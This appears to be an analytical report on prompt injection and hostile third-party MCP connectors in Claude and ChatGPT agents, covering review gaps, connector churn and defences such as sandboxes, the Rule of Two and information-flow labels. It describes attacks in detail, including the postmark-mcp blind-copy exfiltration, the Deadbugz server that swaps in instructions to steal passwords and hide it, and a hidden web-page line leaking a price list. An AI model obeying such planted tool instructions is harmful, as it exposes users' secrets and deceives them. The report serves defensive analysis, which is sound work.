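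An automatic assessment picks connectors for the closer review based on usefulness, and authors can't apply for that review. This makes sense because a fault in a popular connector affects more people, but a little-used connector that can delete customer records may never get beyond the automatic scan. Once a user connects it, its tools run the same way as a Verified connector's.

OpenAI says on its help page for custom servers that it reviews the apps in its registry before making them available, but the page doesn't describe the tests. For a custom server in a company workspace, OpenAI leaves the review to the customer. An administrator connects the server privately, tries it and then publishes it to colleagues. On Enterprise and Education plans, the administrator can also switch off individual actions, for example to let employees search a supplier database but not edit it.

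| Route to the user | Review beforehand | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Verified | Automatic scan, then a functional test of each tool | The tools worked on the day of the test |
| Claude, Community | Automatic scan | The scan found no breach of policy |
| Claude, Custom | None by Anthropic | Nothing |
| ChatGPT, registry app | Review by OpenAI | OpenAI approved the app |
| ChatGPT, custom server in a company workspace | Testing by the customer's administrator | Depends on the administrator |

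Many public marketplaces don't even run an automatic scan. OX Security reports that nine of eleven MCP marketplaces accepted a malicious server without review, and that only GitHub's registry blocked it.

### What a working tool doesn't show

Anthropic's checklist for connector authors is mostly about whether tools work and match their descriptions. Every tool must return a successful response to valid input. Authors must supply a login to a test account full of data and put reading and writing in separate tools. Anthropic rejects a catch-all tool that can fetch or delete a record, even if the description explains the difference.

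The split matters because Claude uses each tool's label to decide when to ask the user. Tools labelled read-only can run without confirmation, while those labelled destructive always prompt the user. A review gives some protection against false labels, since a person who tests each tool might notice that a "read-only" one has deleted something. An automatic scan seems less likely to catch this.

Anthropic says that verification "isn't a security audit". A functional test sends a tool the input it expects, while an auditor also tries input designed to break it. Akamai, a network and security company, came closer to an audit when it used an AI-supported tool to examine about 300 official MCP servers. It reported vulnerabilities in servers for three databases: Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and Alibaba RDS.

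The Doris server checked an agent's query but not the field for the database name, which it placed in front of the query. An attacker who controlled that field could insert a whole command. A functional test with an ordinary database name would have passed. The Pinot server required no login when it ran over a network, and it checked only that queries began with "SELECT". Apache patched the Doris server about a month after Akamai's report, and the Pinot server gained an optional login. Alibaba decided not to fix its server, which let anyone who could reach it look up how the database's tables were organised.

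Akamai's tool may have missed some vulnerable servers, so the three it found in 300 can't be used to estimate how many are vulnerable. Automated scans can also flag far too much. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an AI agent flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities across about 19,000 servers, and a second agent cut these to just over 15,000. An agent built on a different model then checked a random 2,287 of those and upheld only 438, or 19%. Anthropic's scan looks for policy breaches rather than vulnerabilities, so its error rate could be quite different. But a developer that relies on an automatic scan should measure how often it misses problems and how often it raises false alarms before citing it in a claim.

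### Excluding a capability

Anthropic's directory policy bars connectors that serve advertisements, transfer money or other financial assets, or use AI models to generate images, video or audio. Anthropic can make exceptions in writing, and it allows design tools that produce things like diagrams.

A rule like the one on money can be more useful than a functional test for supporting a pre-launch claim. If no connector in the directory can make a payment, the developer doesn't have to estimate how often the agent would refuse to pay a thief. It only has to check that the rule holds, and it can do most of that by going through the tools.

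However, the rule applies only to the directory. A user can still add one of the many public payment servers as a custom connector, or have the office assistant pay through its browser. A customer could therefore lose money through the assistant even if the developer truthfully states that no connector in its directory moves money.

### One connector at a time

Some of Anthropic's rules cover how one connector affects others. A tool's description must not conflict with other software in the directory, make Claude call tools the user didn't ask for, or interfere with Claude's calls to other tools. A reviewer can check most of this by reading a single connector's text.

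The checklist has no test in which two connectors run together, so it can't catch a leak that needs both. Anthropic can hardly test all of the directory's roughly 450,000 pairs, but a customer shouldn't take two Verified labels as evidence that the connectors are safe together.

A review of one connector may not cover every system that handles a request. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* examined all 487 connectors in Claude's directory at the time and found that 189 appeared to call a second AI service. Such a connector might send the user's document to another company's model for a summary. The connector's operator could replace that model without changing the tool's name, description or inputs.

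### How often connectors change

PromptArmor also measured how quickly reviews go out of date. Its *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors across both products for six weeks from mid-May 2026 and found that 931 of them, or 37%, had changed. PromptArmor sells a monitoring service, so it benefits if customers find this alarming, but other researchers could repeat most of the work by saving tool lists and comparing them.

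The 37% includes any change to a connector's tools, descriptions, inputs or permissions, and changes to permissions were a small part of it:

| Change during the study | Number |
|---|---|
| Tools added to existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Tool descriptions rewritten | 1,127 |
| Tools that changed the inputs they accept | 664 |
| Connectors that began sending general instructions to the model | 283 |
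| New permission scopes requested | 86 |
| Connectors that changed the address they use | 50 |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools for writing | 21 |
| Individual tools reclassified from read-only to writing | 12 |

Most of these changes were probably ordinary product updates, but some were large. Dropbox's connector went from 8 tools to 24, and the number that could write rose from 3 to 10. Slack's went from 14 tools to 32, and the new ones could delete messages and invite people to channels.

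The 283 connectors gained new instructions because OpenAI added a field to ChatGPT in which a server can send instructions to the model. A reviewer who had approved one of these connectors a month earlier couldn't have read its instructions, because the field didn't exist yet. For example, a company called Aleph uses its connector's instructions to ask the model to submit feedback whenever a tool gives a wrong or incomplete result. PromptArmor points out that this feedback could include sensitive data from the user's work.

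### What this means for 40 connectors

If 63% of connectors go six weeks without changing, and changes are independent and equally likely each week, an average of about three of the office assistant's 40 connectors would change each week. The chance that none changes in a given week is 0.63^(40/6), or about 5%. It would be about 7% if a third of connectors, rather than 37%, changed in six weeks.

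The true chance of a quiet week may be lower still. PromptArmor describes the 2,517 connectors as already live, but the two catalogues together had only about 1,440 in early May and about 2,470 at the end of June, so the 2,517 must include many that appeared during the study and had less time to change. If all 931 changed connectors were among the original 1,440, the share that changed would be 65% rather than 37%. Changes are also unevenly spread. Datadog alone had 310 change events, and Slack, GitHub and Dropbox were among the connectors that changed most, so a directory of well-known connectors would probably change faster than average. But changes that come in bursts, as with the new instruction field, would leave more quiet weeks.

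The more serious changes are much rarer. Only 21 of the 2,517 connectors, or 0.8%, went from read-only to being able to write. But at that rate, the chance that at least one of the 40 will change this way is about 28% over six weeks and 95% over a year.

A change to one connector affects many test results because each connector belongs to many sets. After six weeks at the 37% rate, about 15 connectors would have changed and 25 would not. The unchanged 25 form only 2,625 of the original 10,700 sets of one to three, so about three quarters of the sets would contain at least one changed connector. The earlier bound of about 1% from 300 clean tests would still apply to the agent as it was in May, but the developer would need to test a new sample to get a bound for July.

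### Does an ordinary update matter?

In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether changes such as a new tool or a clearer description affect how agents behave on ordinary tasks. They studied the version histories of 515 servers and found that 32.5% of the tools in the earliest versions had changed by the latest one, and another 22.1% were gone. They then had Claude Opus 4.5 make similar changes to 123 servers, in up to five rounds, while keeping the tools working. Twelve models attempted 201 tasks with the original and the changed servers, and another model scored their work out of 10.

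GPT-5.4's average score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 after five rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 7.22 to 6.18. Claude Opus 4.6's fell less, from 7.15 to 6.77. In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The original agent searched by city and got a perfect score. After a new description included a suggestion to look up station codes first, the agent searched for trains between only one pair of stations and scored 5. Adding a tool and rewriting a description were among the most damaging kinds of change, and they are also the two most common in PromptArmor's count.

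Liu and colleagues also tested real versions of 50 servers, and GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on the current versions and 6.63 on the historical ones. They present this as confirmation of their simulation, but it suggests that the real updates made the servers easier to use. The simplest explanation for both the simulated and the real results is that the tasks suited one version of each server, so agents did worse on any other version, older or newer. For a developer, a result on one version still doesn't reliably predict the result on the next.

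The benchmark contains no attacks, so it doesn't show whether updates make an agent easier to hijack. A developer could find out by running its hostile-tool tests on two successive versions of the same connector.

### Servers that turned hostile

Some changes are deliberate attacks. In a "rug pull", a provider offers a useful server until people depend on it, then quietly adds something malicious. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that MCP implementations had no mandatory system for signing versions or auditing changes, which makes such changes hard for users to spot.

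The best-known case is a package called postmark-mcp, which let agents send e-mail. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, 15 versions worked properly. The only change in version 1.0.16 was an added line of code that sent a blind copy of every message to the developer's server. The package also impersonated a legitimate project of the same name by the company behind Postmark.

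Nobody knows how many people lost messages. Koi guessed that 300 organisations were using the package, assuming that a fifth of its 1,500 weekly downloads were active. The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 total downloads and an upload date of 15 September 2025, so the package probably didn't have that many users for long.

*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a server that seems designed to get past a reviewer. It offers two harmless tools, one to format text and one to summarise it. After a client has made three tool calls, the server returns different tool descriptions, with instructions for the agent to search the user's computer for passwords and keys and to hide this from the user. A reviewer who tested each tool once would make only two calls and see nothing wrong. A reviewer who made a third call would see the change only after requesting the tool list again.

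In August 2026, the attacker tried to spread the server by proposing 23 changes to other people's GitHub projects in 74 minutes. None of the projects had merged the change when Fogel checked. The case is therefore good evidence that the technique works, but not that it has hurt anyone. Neither Fogel nor Koi reports that the servers had passed a review by Anthropic or OpenAI.

A connector can also change hands because its owner has lost interest. Liu and colleagues checked 1,869 remotely hosted servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. Most of the failures were errors rather than missing domains. But OX found that more than 100 of 5,095 hostnames in three public registries (over 2%) no longer led to a server, and that some of the domains were for sale, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*.

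### What a frozen tool list can stop

ChatGPT has a partial defence for company workspaces. After an administrator approves a custom server, ChatGPT uses a "frozen" snapshot of the server's tools and inputs, according to OpenAI. If the developer later adds a tool, employees can't use it until the administrator refreshes the list and publishes the update. On Enterprise and Education plans, ChatGPT shows the administrator what has changed and leaves new actions off by default. An administrator who had approved a connector with 8 tools, as Dropbox's had in May, would have to switch on each of the 16 new ones.

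OpenAI doesn't notify administrators when an app needs another review. If the server's tools no longer match the snapshot, employees may get errors with no instruction to ask for an update. The administrator may first hear of a change from a colleague whose work has stopped, which could make a careful second review harder.

Fogel recommends something similar for any host. The host would compute a fingerprint of each tool's definition at approval, compare it with later versions, and ask for approval again if they differ. This would catch the Deadbugz server when it changed its descriptions. OpenAI's snapshot probably would too, if it includes descriptions as well as inputs. But neither method covers what a tool returns, so the attacker could put the same instructions in the summariser's output.

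The postmark-mcp attack would get past both defences, because the tool kept its name and purpose while the code behind it changed. Users of that package could have stayed on version 1.0.15, since the code ran on their own machines. With a remote server, the operator decides which version runs for each call, and customers can't choose to stay on an earlier one. The advantage is that the operator can fix a flaw like the one in Doris immediately, without waiting for every customer's administrator to approve the fix.

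The developer has to watch what the connector does to notice a change in remote code. The office assistant's developer could send a test message through the mail connector every day and check the mail company's log for recipients that the agent didn't choose. That would have exposed postmark-mcp's blind copies if the server treated the test account like any other. A hostile operator may recognise an account that sends the same message at nine each morning, so the tests should resemble a normal day's work. They should also make more than three calls and fetch the tool list again at the end.

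## Limits that hold whatever tool is attached

The developer of the office assistant can't test a connector that a colleague will write next month, but it can decide what any connector may receive. Every MCP call goes through the host before it reaches the server, so the host can check each call against a rule and block any that break it. If the rule is, for example, that no confidential file goes to an unapproved server, the developer has to show that the check works and that no call can avoid it, but doesn't need to know what the server would have done with the file.

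How much a check can guarantee depends on whether a user, a model or ordinary code makes the decision. Users sometimes click the wrong button and attackers can mislead a model, but ordinary code always returns the same result for the same input.

### Approval prompts

An approval prompt leaves the decision to the user, but in ChatGPT's developer mode, a dishonest tool author can avoid the prompt by falsely labeling a tool read-only. A host could prevent this by ignoring the labels on tools from custom servers and treating all of those tools as write tools.

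A tool correctly labelled read-only can still leak data, because it receives the agent's query. If the agent includes the confidential price list in a call to `look_up_supplier`, the list leaks and the user never sees an approval prompt.

When ChatGPT does ask for approval, the user can open the call and read exactly what the agent would send. OpenAI advises users to let ChatGPT remember an approval only if they trust the application to make further writes without asking. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) states that writes to custom servers always require explicit confirmation by design. This claim is consistent with remembered approvals only if one click counts as confirmation of every later call.

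OX Security tested what a standing approval allows, using Claude Code with Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model from 2024. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a malicious server asked for a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested sensitive files, including `.env`, where programmers often keep passwords and keys, and got them without another prompt. In OX's paraphrase, Anthropic replied that this was the documented behaviour, and that a model's ability to spot malicious content is a best-effort heuristic rather than a security boundary.

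Infosecurity Magazine reports no result for a newer model. A newer model would probably refuse more often, given how much injection resistance has improved, but the standing approval would still let the request through whenever the model complied. An approval for one folder rather than every file would have required a second approval prompt with any model.

People tire of approval prompts as the number grows. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In an illustrative snapshot of internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The default mode would have interrupted the user for the other 720. Frustrated users switch to "Full Access" mode, in which the environment enforces no rules.

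OpenAI had a separate agent review those 720 actions. It approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found safer alternatives for four of those and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Three interruptions are much easier to take seriously than 720. But the reviewer is also a model, so an attacker may be able to mislead it too. The snapshot also doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions a careful person would have stopped.

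### Sandboxes, permissions and allowlists

In that snapshot, 93% of the actions ran without anyone having to judge them, because the sandbox limited the damage they could do. The US National Security Agency (NSA) recommends relying on such limits. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) quotes the protocol's documentation, which states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", so hosts, servers and the systems they run on must enforce them.

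The guidance recommends isolating each tool with the operating system's own controls, such as AppContainers on Windows or AppArmor on Linux. The system should deny a running server access to any files or internal networks it doesn't need. Outgoing connections should pass through a proxy that forwards traffic only to listed addresses and only by listed methods. The NSA also suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data, so that a weather tool doesn't run alongside one that reads health records. Logs should record every call with its exact parameters and the identities involved.

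A developer can't sandbox a server that runs on someone else's machine, so for a remote connector it can only limit what the agent sends and what the agent does with the reply. An allowlist (a list of permitted addresses) is a fairly crude limit because it controls where data goes but not which data is sent. Once the colleague's server is on the list, the proxy will forward both a supplier's name and a confidential price list to it.

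Permissions at the service can be more precise. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it may take there. The NSA gives the example of a GitHub server to which users granted blanket access. Malicious or compromised tools could then read a private code repository and publish its contents in a public one. A credential that could only read one repository would have prevented this. GitHub itself would have enforced the limit, even if both the model and the connector had misbehaved. However, developers depend on each service to offer such narrow credentials.

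### What the July 2026 revision leaves to implementers

The NSA's guidance predates the MCP revision of July 2026, which removed sessions from the protocol. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, lists the checks that now fall to the people who build hosts, gateways and servers:

| Change in the protocol | What implementers have to check |
|---|---|
| Each request stands alone | Every call, since a check at the start of a session no longer covers the rest |
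| Handles carry saved state from one call to the next | Whether the caller is entitled to use the handle |
| Servers use standard sign-in tokens | Whether a token issued for one server works on another, which it shouldn't |
| Long tasks can run in the background | Whether the person asking for the result is the one who started the task |
| Servers can send interactive pages for the host to display | Whether an attacker has stored a script in the page |

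Handles are the most relevant of these to prompt injection. A handle is a string in the conversation, so injected text might get the agent to reveal one or use one the attacker supplied. ChatGPT's sign-in tokens are safer because, according to OpenAI, its platform attaches them to calls outside the model's context, where injected instructions can't make the model repeat them. Handles do pass through the model, so the server has to check who is using each one.

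A company can do many of these checks in one place by routing its agents' calls through a gateway. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, recommends a gateway for anything beyond a handful of servers, because otherwise the checks depend on each server's author. The NSA is more cautious and describes security proxies that understand MCP as limited and still maturing. It also isn't always clear what the protocol requires. Dhamsania says that the July revision obliges clients to validate a token's issuer, but also advises doing so before it becomes mandatory. A developer should check the specification before citing this validation as a protection for its users.

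### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits what an agent can combine in one session. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval. Meta's example is an e-mail agent that receives spam telling it to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The attack fails if the agent reads mail only from trusted senders (no A), runs in a test environment without private data (no B), or has a person check any message to an unfamiliar address before it is sent (no unsupervised C).

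An unknown connector brings properties A and C, because its replies are untrustworthy inputs and every call to it is external communication. Under the rule, that leaves only B to remove. The office assistant could enforce this by opening a fresh session, without file storage, mail or signed-in browser accounts, whenever an employee switches on a custom connector. The developer can test that restriction without seeing any custom connectors, but an employee can't use that session to compare a supplier's offer with the company's price list.

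Meta allows a one-way switch that would help here. The assistant could look up the supplier, disable all outside communication, and only then open the price list. Any instructions from the connector would still be in its context, but it would have no way to send the list out. Those instructions might still distort the comparison. The assistant would also need to be unable to change files, since an attacker may prefer to delete the list rather than steal it.

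Meta warns that a design can follow the rule and still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. It also says the rule isn't enough to protect against other threats, including agents' own mistakes and "attacker uplift" (help the agent gives an attacker).

### Labels that travel with the data

The Rule of Two treats a whole session as either having private data or not. Information-flow control instead labels each piece of data and restricts a call only if the labels require it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system of this kind.

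FIDES gives data a confidentiality label and an integrity label. In the simplest version, data is either public or secret, and anything that combines the two is secret. A richer version records the set of people *R* who may read each item. When the agent combines items *x* and *y*, only people who may read both can read the result:

*R*(*x* combined with *y*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*)

If Ana and Ben may read a price list, and Ben and Chen may read a contract, then only Ben may read a summary of both. Integrity works in a similar way, so that a mixture of trusted and untrusted text counts as untrusted. The system then runs in a loop:

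1. The host labels the user's request and every tool result.
2. If a result would change the conversation's label and so restrict later calls, FIDES stores it in a variable. The model sees only the variable's name.
3. The model proposes a call. It can pass a variable to a tool without reading what is inside.
4. If the model needs to know something about the contents, it can ask a quarantined model, which has no tools and has to answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no.
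5. Before a consequential call, ordinary code compares the labels with the policy and either makes the call or refuses.

Costa and colleagues describe the guarantee as a combination of safety and "explicit secrecy". The guarantee covers data the agent passes on directly or in altered form, but not everything an observer could infer from the agent's behaviour. If the assistant contacts a supplier only when a contract is about to expire, the supplier may guess the date even though no text from the contract has left the company. The researchers say the guarantee is enough to stop most practical injections.

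CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, goes further by fixing the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes how a privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools, while a quarantined model without tools extracts values from untrusted text. A malicious web page can't add a step because the program is written before the agent reads the page.

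The page could still change a value, such as the address the program sends a file to. The interpreter therefore tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks those tags against a policy before each call.

### A blocked call, step by step

Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to compare a paper supplier's web prices with the confidential price list, and to use the colleague's `look_up_supplier` connector to find the supplier's delivery times. Before launch, the developer set a policy that custom connectors may receive only public data.

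1. The host labels the employee's request trusted and public.
2. The agent opens the supplier's page, and the host labels the text untrusted and public. A hidden line on the page tells the agent to paste the whole price list into the connector's query "to verify the account".
3. The agent opens the price list through the file storage connector. Only three employees have access to the file, so the host labels it confidential. The conversation now contains both texts, and anything the model writes from here on counts as untrusted and confidential.
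4. The model follows the hidden line and proposes a call to `look_up_supplier` with the price list in the query.
5. The host compares the query's label with what a custom connector may receive. Since the query is confidential, the host doesn't send it, and tells the employee what the agent tried to do.

The host blocked the call without having to detect the attack. It didn't examine the hidden line or the connector's code, and it would also have blocked the call if the model had pasted the list in by mistake.

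However, this simple version also blocks the harmless query. After step 3, anything the model writes counts as confidential, even the supplier's name, because the price list is in its context. FIDES avoids this by keeping the list in a variable. What the model writes then stays public, so it can still ask about delivery times, and the quarantined model can compare the prices. If the model tries to pass the variable to the connector, the variable's label blocks the call.

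A rule like this is much easier to test than a model's resistance to attack. The tester can replace the model with a script that attempts every forbidden call, which is worse than anything a model would do under prompt injection. Two confidentiality labels, two integrity labels and, say, five kinds of recipient give 20 cases to check, compared with 10,700 sets of up to three connectors. The tester also has to check that labels survive summarising, translation and copying between files. Any failure would be a bug to fix, so the tester would not need to estimate a failure rate.

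Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions can be trusted, which doesn't hold in an open ecosystem because whoever writes a custom connector also writes its description. The model reads that description before it does anything else. If the host labels it untrusted, a policy that forbids consequential actions in an untrusted context will block nearly everything. The confidentiality rule in the example still works, because it doesn't depend on what influenced the model. CaMeL probably has a similar weakness, since its privileged model needs information about what the tools do before it can write a plan. A company could reduce the problem by having an administrator write or approve the descriptions and then freezing them.

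### What the labels cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines ordinary agent tasks with prompt injections. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in the benchmark. Without policy checks, practical attacks worked against every agent design they tested, including FIDES, so hiding data in variables wasn't enough by itself.

With policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent when both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used the o1 reasoning model. The basic agent was presumably under the same policies, because FIDES did 6.3% worse than the basic agent when policies were not enforced. A developer deciding whether to adopt labels needs to know how FIDES with its policies on compares with an ordinary agent that has none. The models tested are also old, so a developer should repeat the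 test with its own models.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminates nearly all the injections in AgentDojo at "comparable task performance", but gives no figure. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. That seems reasonable for failures where the model writes a bad program, but better planning won't help when the policy forbids something the user wants.

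Tasks are hardest when the agent has to read something before it can decide what to do. "Forward this file to Ben" needs the same call whatever the file contains, but "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" can't have a fixed plan, because the next call depends on what is in the list. An agent that can pass variables but never read their contents can't do such tasks. Quarantined models make some of them possible, but an agent that takes instructions from a to-do list must trust whoever can write to the list.

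### Wrong labels and ways around the host

A label can be wrong even when the code that checks it works correctly. If someone put the salary file in a folder open to the whole company, a host that copies the folder's permissions will label the file as readable by everyone there. Costa and colleagues also treat user messages as trusted and public, so an employee who pastes the price list into the chat removes its protection. The usual remedy is to label anything uncertain as secret and untrusted. This makes the assistant less useful, and employees may look for another tool if too many calls are blocked. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes a version in which both tools and data carry tags. The developer could then give every custom connector the same cautious tags without relying on its author.

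The more serious objection is that data may leave without passing the host's check. Unless something restricts it, a server on the user's own computer can open files and contact the internet without waiting for a tool call, so the host's labels have no effect. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports a related finding by OX Security. An agent called GPT Researcher let users supply the command that starts a local server, and the computer would run any command they entered, even if no server started. OX traced this to Anthropic's original MCP code. Anthropic replied that it wasn't a valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the change.

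That reply makes the approval prompt the real limit again. A developer who wants something stronger can accept only remote servers, or run local ones in a sandbox that can reach the network only through a proxy with the same rules as the host. The office assistant's code tool needs the same kind of sandbox, because the host receives a single `run_code` call even if the program inside reads ten files and contacts twenty addresses.

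Remote services can also move data without passing it through the host. If a connector offers one tool that copies a private repository into a public one, the host receives only the names of the two repositories. It could block the call if it could check who can read each one, but otherwise the company has to rely on narrow permissions at the service.

### Users who authorise the harm

Nearly all these limits protect the user or the user's employer. They do little against a user who intends harm and may own the server that receives the data. An agent can follow the Rule of Two and respect every label while helping such a user compile files on private individuals. Sandboxes and allowlists help somewhat if the developer controls them, but custom servers can bypass them.

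Classifiers and account monitoring are the measures against misuse that apply whatever tool is attached. Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's systems, along with the arguments of each tool call and the text the tool returns, even when a third party runs the tool. For custom MCP apps, OpenAI says it screens prompts against its policies, blocks known malicious domains, checks write actions, and moderates tool calls as they happen and afterwards. OpenAI's list of these measures doesn't include success rates.

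There is little public evidence on how well such measures work on tool calls. The classifier that Zhang and colleagues tried reduced successful attacks by about a quarter, but those attacks came from hostile tools and the users were innocent. Anthropic's investigation of GTG-1002 and its banning of 832 accounts show that monitoring catches some serious misuse, though nobody outside the company can tell what share. Monitoring can also detect misuse too late, as it did for the organisations GTG-1002 had already broken into.

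A developer can measure its classifiers by running harmful and permitted tasks through stand-in tools and recording how many of each the classifiers flag. It should score whole sessions rather than single calls, and repeat the test with misleading tool names. A user who writes a server can disguise a task by calling a tool `step_3` instead of `scan_network` and returning results in a private code. But the model can't help much with a task it doesn't understand, so some sign of the purpose will often appear in the conversation.

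False alarms limit what a developer can do with a flag. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of a million sessions, it will flag 90 malicious ones and 9,999 innocent ones. Fewer than 1% of the flags are correct, which is too few to justify banning everyone flagged. The developer could pass flagged sessions to a slower, more accurate check, and block calls immediately only for the worst harms. A developer that reports the catch rate should also report the false alarm rate and how long the slower check takes, because an agent can make many calls in the meantime.

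## Wording the claim: first-party tools, named lists or conditions

The office assistant's developer now has test results, a reviewed directory and some rules that the host enforces. Each supports a different claim, and a customer needs to know which tools each claim covers. No set of tests can support the claim "Our safeguards stop prompt injection", because it covers every tool anyone will ever write. The developer can easily support "Our safeguards stopped 300 attacks in January", but that claim is little help to a customer who wants to add a connector in March.

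The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives developers a five-step structure for making and defending a claim about safeguards:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, who might try to get past them and what the developer assumes.
2. List the safeguards. Some limit what the system will do for a user, some keep dangerous users out, and some keep the others working over time.
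3. Document the evidence, such as red-teaming and automated attacks. Third parties should gather or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim, and let outsiders criticise the reasoning.

The AI Security Institute wrote these steps for misuse by users. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds an example safety case, a structured argument that connects a safety claim to its evidence. The steps also work for hostile tools if the developer names the tool's author as an attacker in step 1. The assumptions in step 1 should include which tools the agent can use, because this largely determines how much evidence the developer will need in step 3.

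### Four ways to limit a claim

| Form | What it asserts | Evidence it needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-party tools only | The safeguards work when the agent uses only its developer's own tools | Tests of those tools, alone and together | Every tool that someone else built or operates |
| A named list | The safeguards work with these connectors at these versions | Tests on a sample of sets from the list, and a way to notice changes | Custom connectors and later versions |
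| Any tool that meets stated conditions | The safeguards work even with a tool that nobody has written yet, if it meets the conditions | Tests with varied and hostile tools that meet the conditions, and a check on each new tool | Tools that don't meet the conditions |
| An enforced property | One particular bad outcome can't happen through the host, whatever the tool does | Tests of the rule, and a search for ways around it | Every other kind of harm |

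A claim about first-party tools is broader than it sounds because it covers the browser and the code tool. It therefore has to include a list of the tools, accounts and addresses that the tests covered.

The developer can't freeze a remote connector's code, so an honest claim about a named list would cover "the tool definitions of 15 January" rather than "version 2.3".

A claim about any tool that meets stated conditions relies on assume-guarantee reasoning, a method that computer scientists use to check a large system one part at a time. They write ⟨*A*⟩ *M* ⟨*G*⟩ to mean that guarantee *G* holds whenever component *M* runs in surroundings that satisfy assumption *A*. For an agent and a tool, the reasoning goes like this:

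1. ⟨*A*⟩ agent ⟨*G*⟩. With any tool that satisfies *A*, the agent keeps *G*.
2. ⟨true⟩ tool ⟨*A*⟩. This particular tool satisfies *A*, with no assumption about the agent.
3. Therefore ⟨true⟩ agent and tool ⟨*G*⟩. The two together keep *G*.

The developer can work on line 1 before launch without knowing what the tool will be. Someone then has to establish line 2 for each new tool, which is practical only if they can check *A*.

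Suppose *A* requires that `look_up_supplier` return only a whole number of days between 0 and 365, and that an administrator write its description. The host can discard any other reply. A hostile server could still return a false delivery time, but it could not send the model an instruction. If *A* is "the operator is honest", nobody can check it, and the claim excludes hostile operators by assumption.

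OpenAI has used a condition it could check. Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* describes how OpenAI required custom tools for deep research, a ChatGPT feature that compiles reports, to offer only search and fetch functions. This kept out tools that delete or change data, though a search query could still leak something private. According to OpenAI's help page, connected servers no longer need these two functions, but deep research can still only read from custom apps.

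The guarantee for a language model will usually be a rate rather than a proof. A claim such as "Attacks succeed on fewer than 5% of tools that meet the conditions" is true only of tools like those tested, and an attacker will try to write one of the 5%. An enforced property holds for any tool, provided that the host's labels are right and data can't leave by another route.

### A narrow launch that got wider

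OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) accompanied the launch of ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. The product had a browser, a terminal for running code, and links to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI calls these links "Connectors" in the card and "first-party Connectors" on the web page that introduces it, *ChatGPT agent System Card*. The word "first-party" shows that the launch didn't include other people's servers, but it doesn't appear in the card, which contains the test results.

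OpenAI limited the launch in other ways. The terminal could make requests only to download images and certain datasets. OpenAI turned off ChatGPT's memory so that an attacker couldn't extract what it had stored. The agent paused if the user looked away while the browser was signed in to something sensitive, such as a bank account.

The card warns that an injection could steal data from a connector. But all four of its published injection tests name a browser as the tool:

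| Test | ChatGPT agent resisted | Operator with o3, an earlier OpenAI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or data theft, text browser | 99.5% | No result |
| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% | 89% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation, visual browser | 78% | 80% |
| Theft of data the agent has to fetch first, visual browser | 67% | 75% |

The last test may have included data that the agent fetched through a connector, but the card doesn't specify. These results are for the model alone, without OpenAI's monitors and confirmation prompts, so the full product should have done better. OpenAI also tested the agent on eight tasks in which it might share sensitive data by mistake, and it passed all eight. Even if those tasks were a random sample, a failure rate of up to about 31% would be consistent with that result.

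The card makes a much broader claim about biological weapons. OpenAI states that, with its safeguards in place, "users cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model". This claim doesn't depend on which tools the user has, because the monitors scan user messages, external tool calls and final answers in all of the agent's traffic.

The evidence is substantial, but it doesn't support the word "cannot". The monitor that makes the final decision caught 84% of the dangerous content in a deliberately hard test set. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks, which work on many different requests, and OpenAI patched them all. According to the card, people may find more after launch. The tests could have supported the claim "We know of no universal attack that still works."

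Access then widened in stages:

- By 11 September 2025, developer mode was live, and Johnson (2025), in *Integrate Your Auth0 Secured Remote MCP Server in ChatGPT Developer Mode*, explained how to connect a server. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Adds Full MCP Support to ChatGPT Developer Mode* (2025), ChatGPT's built-in tools had mainly read data until then.
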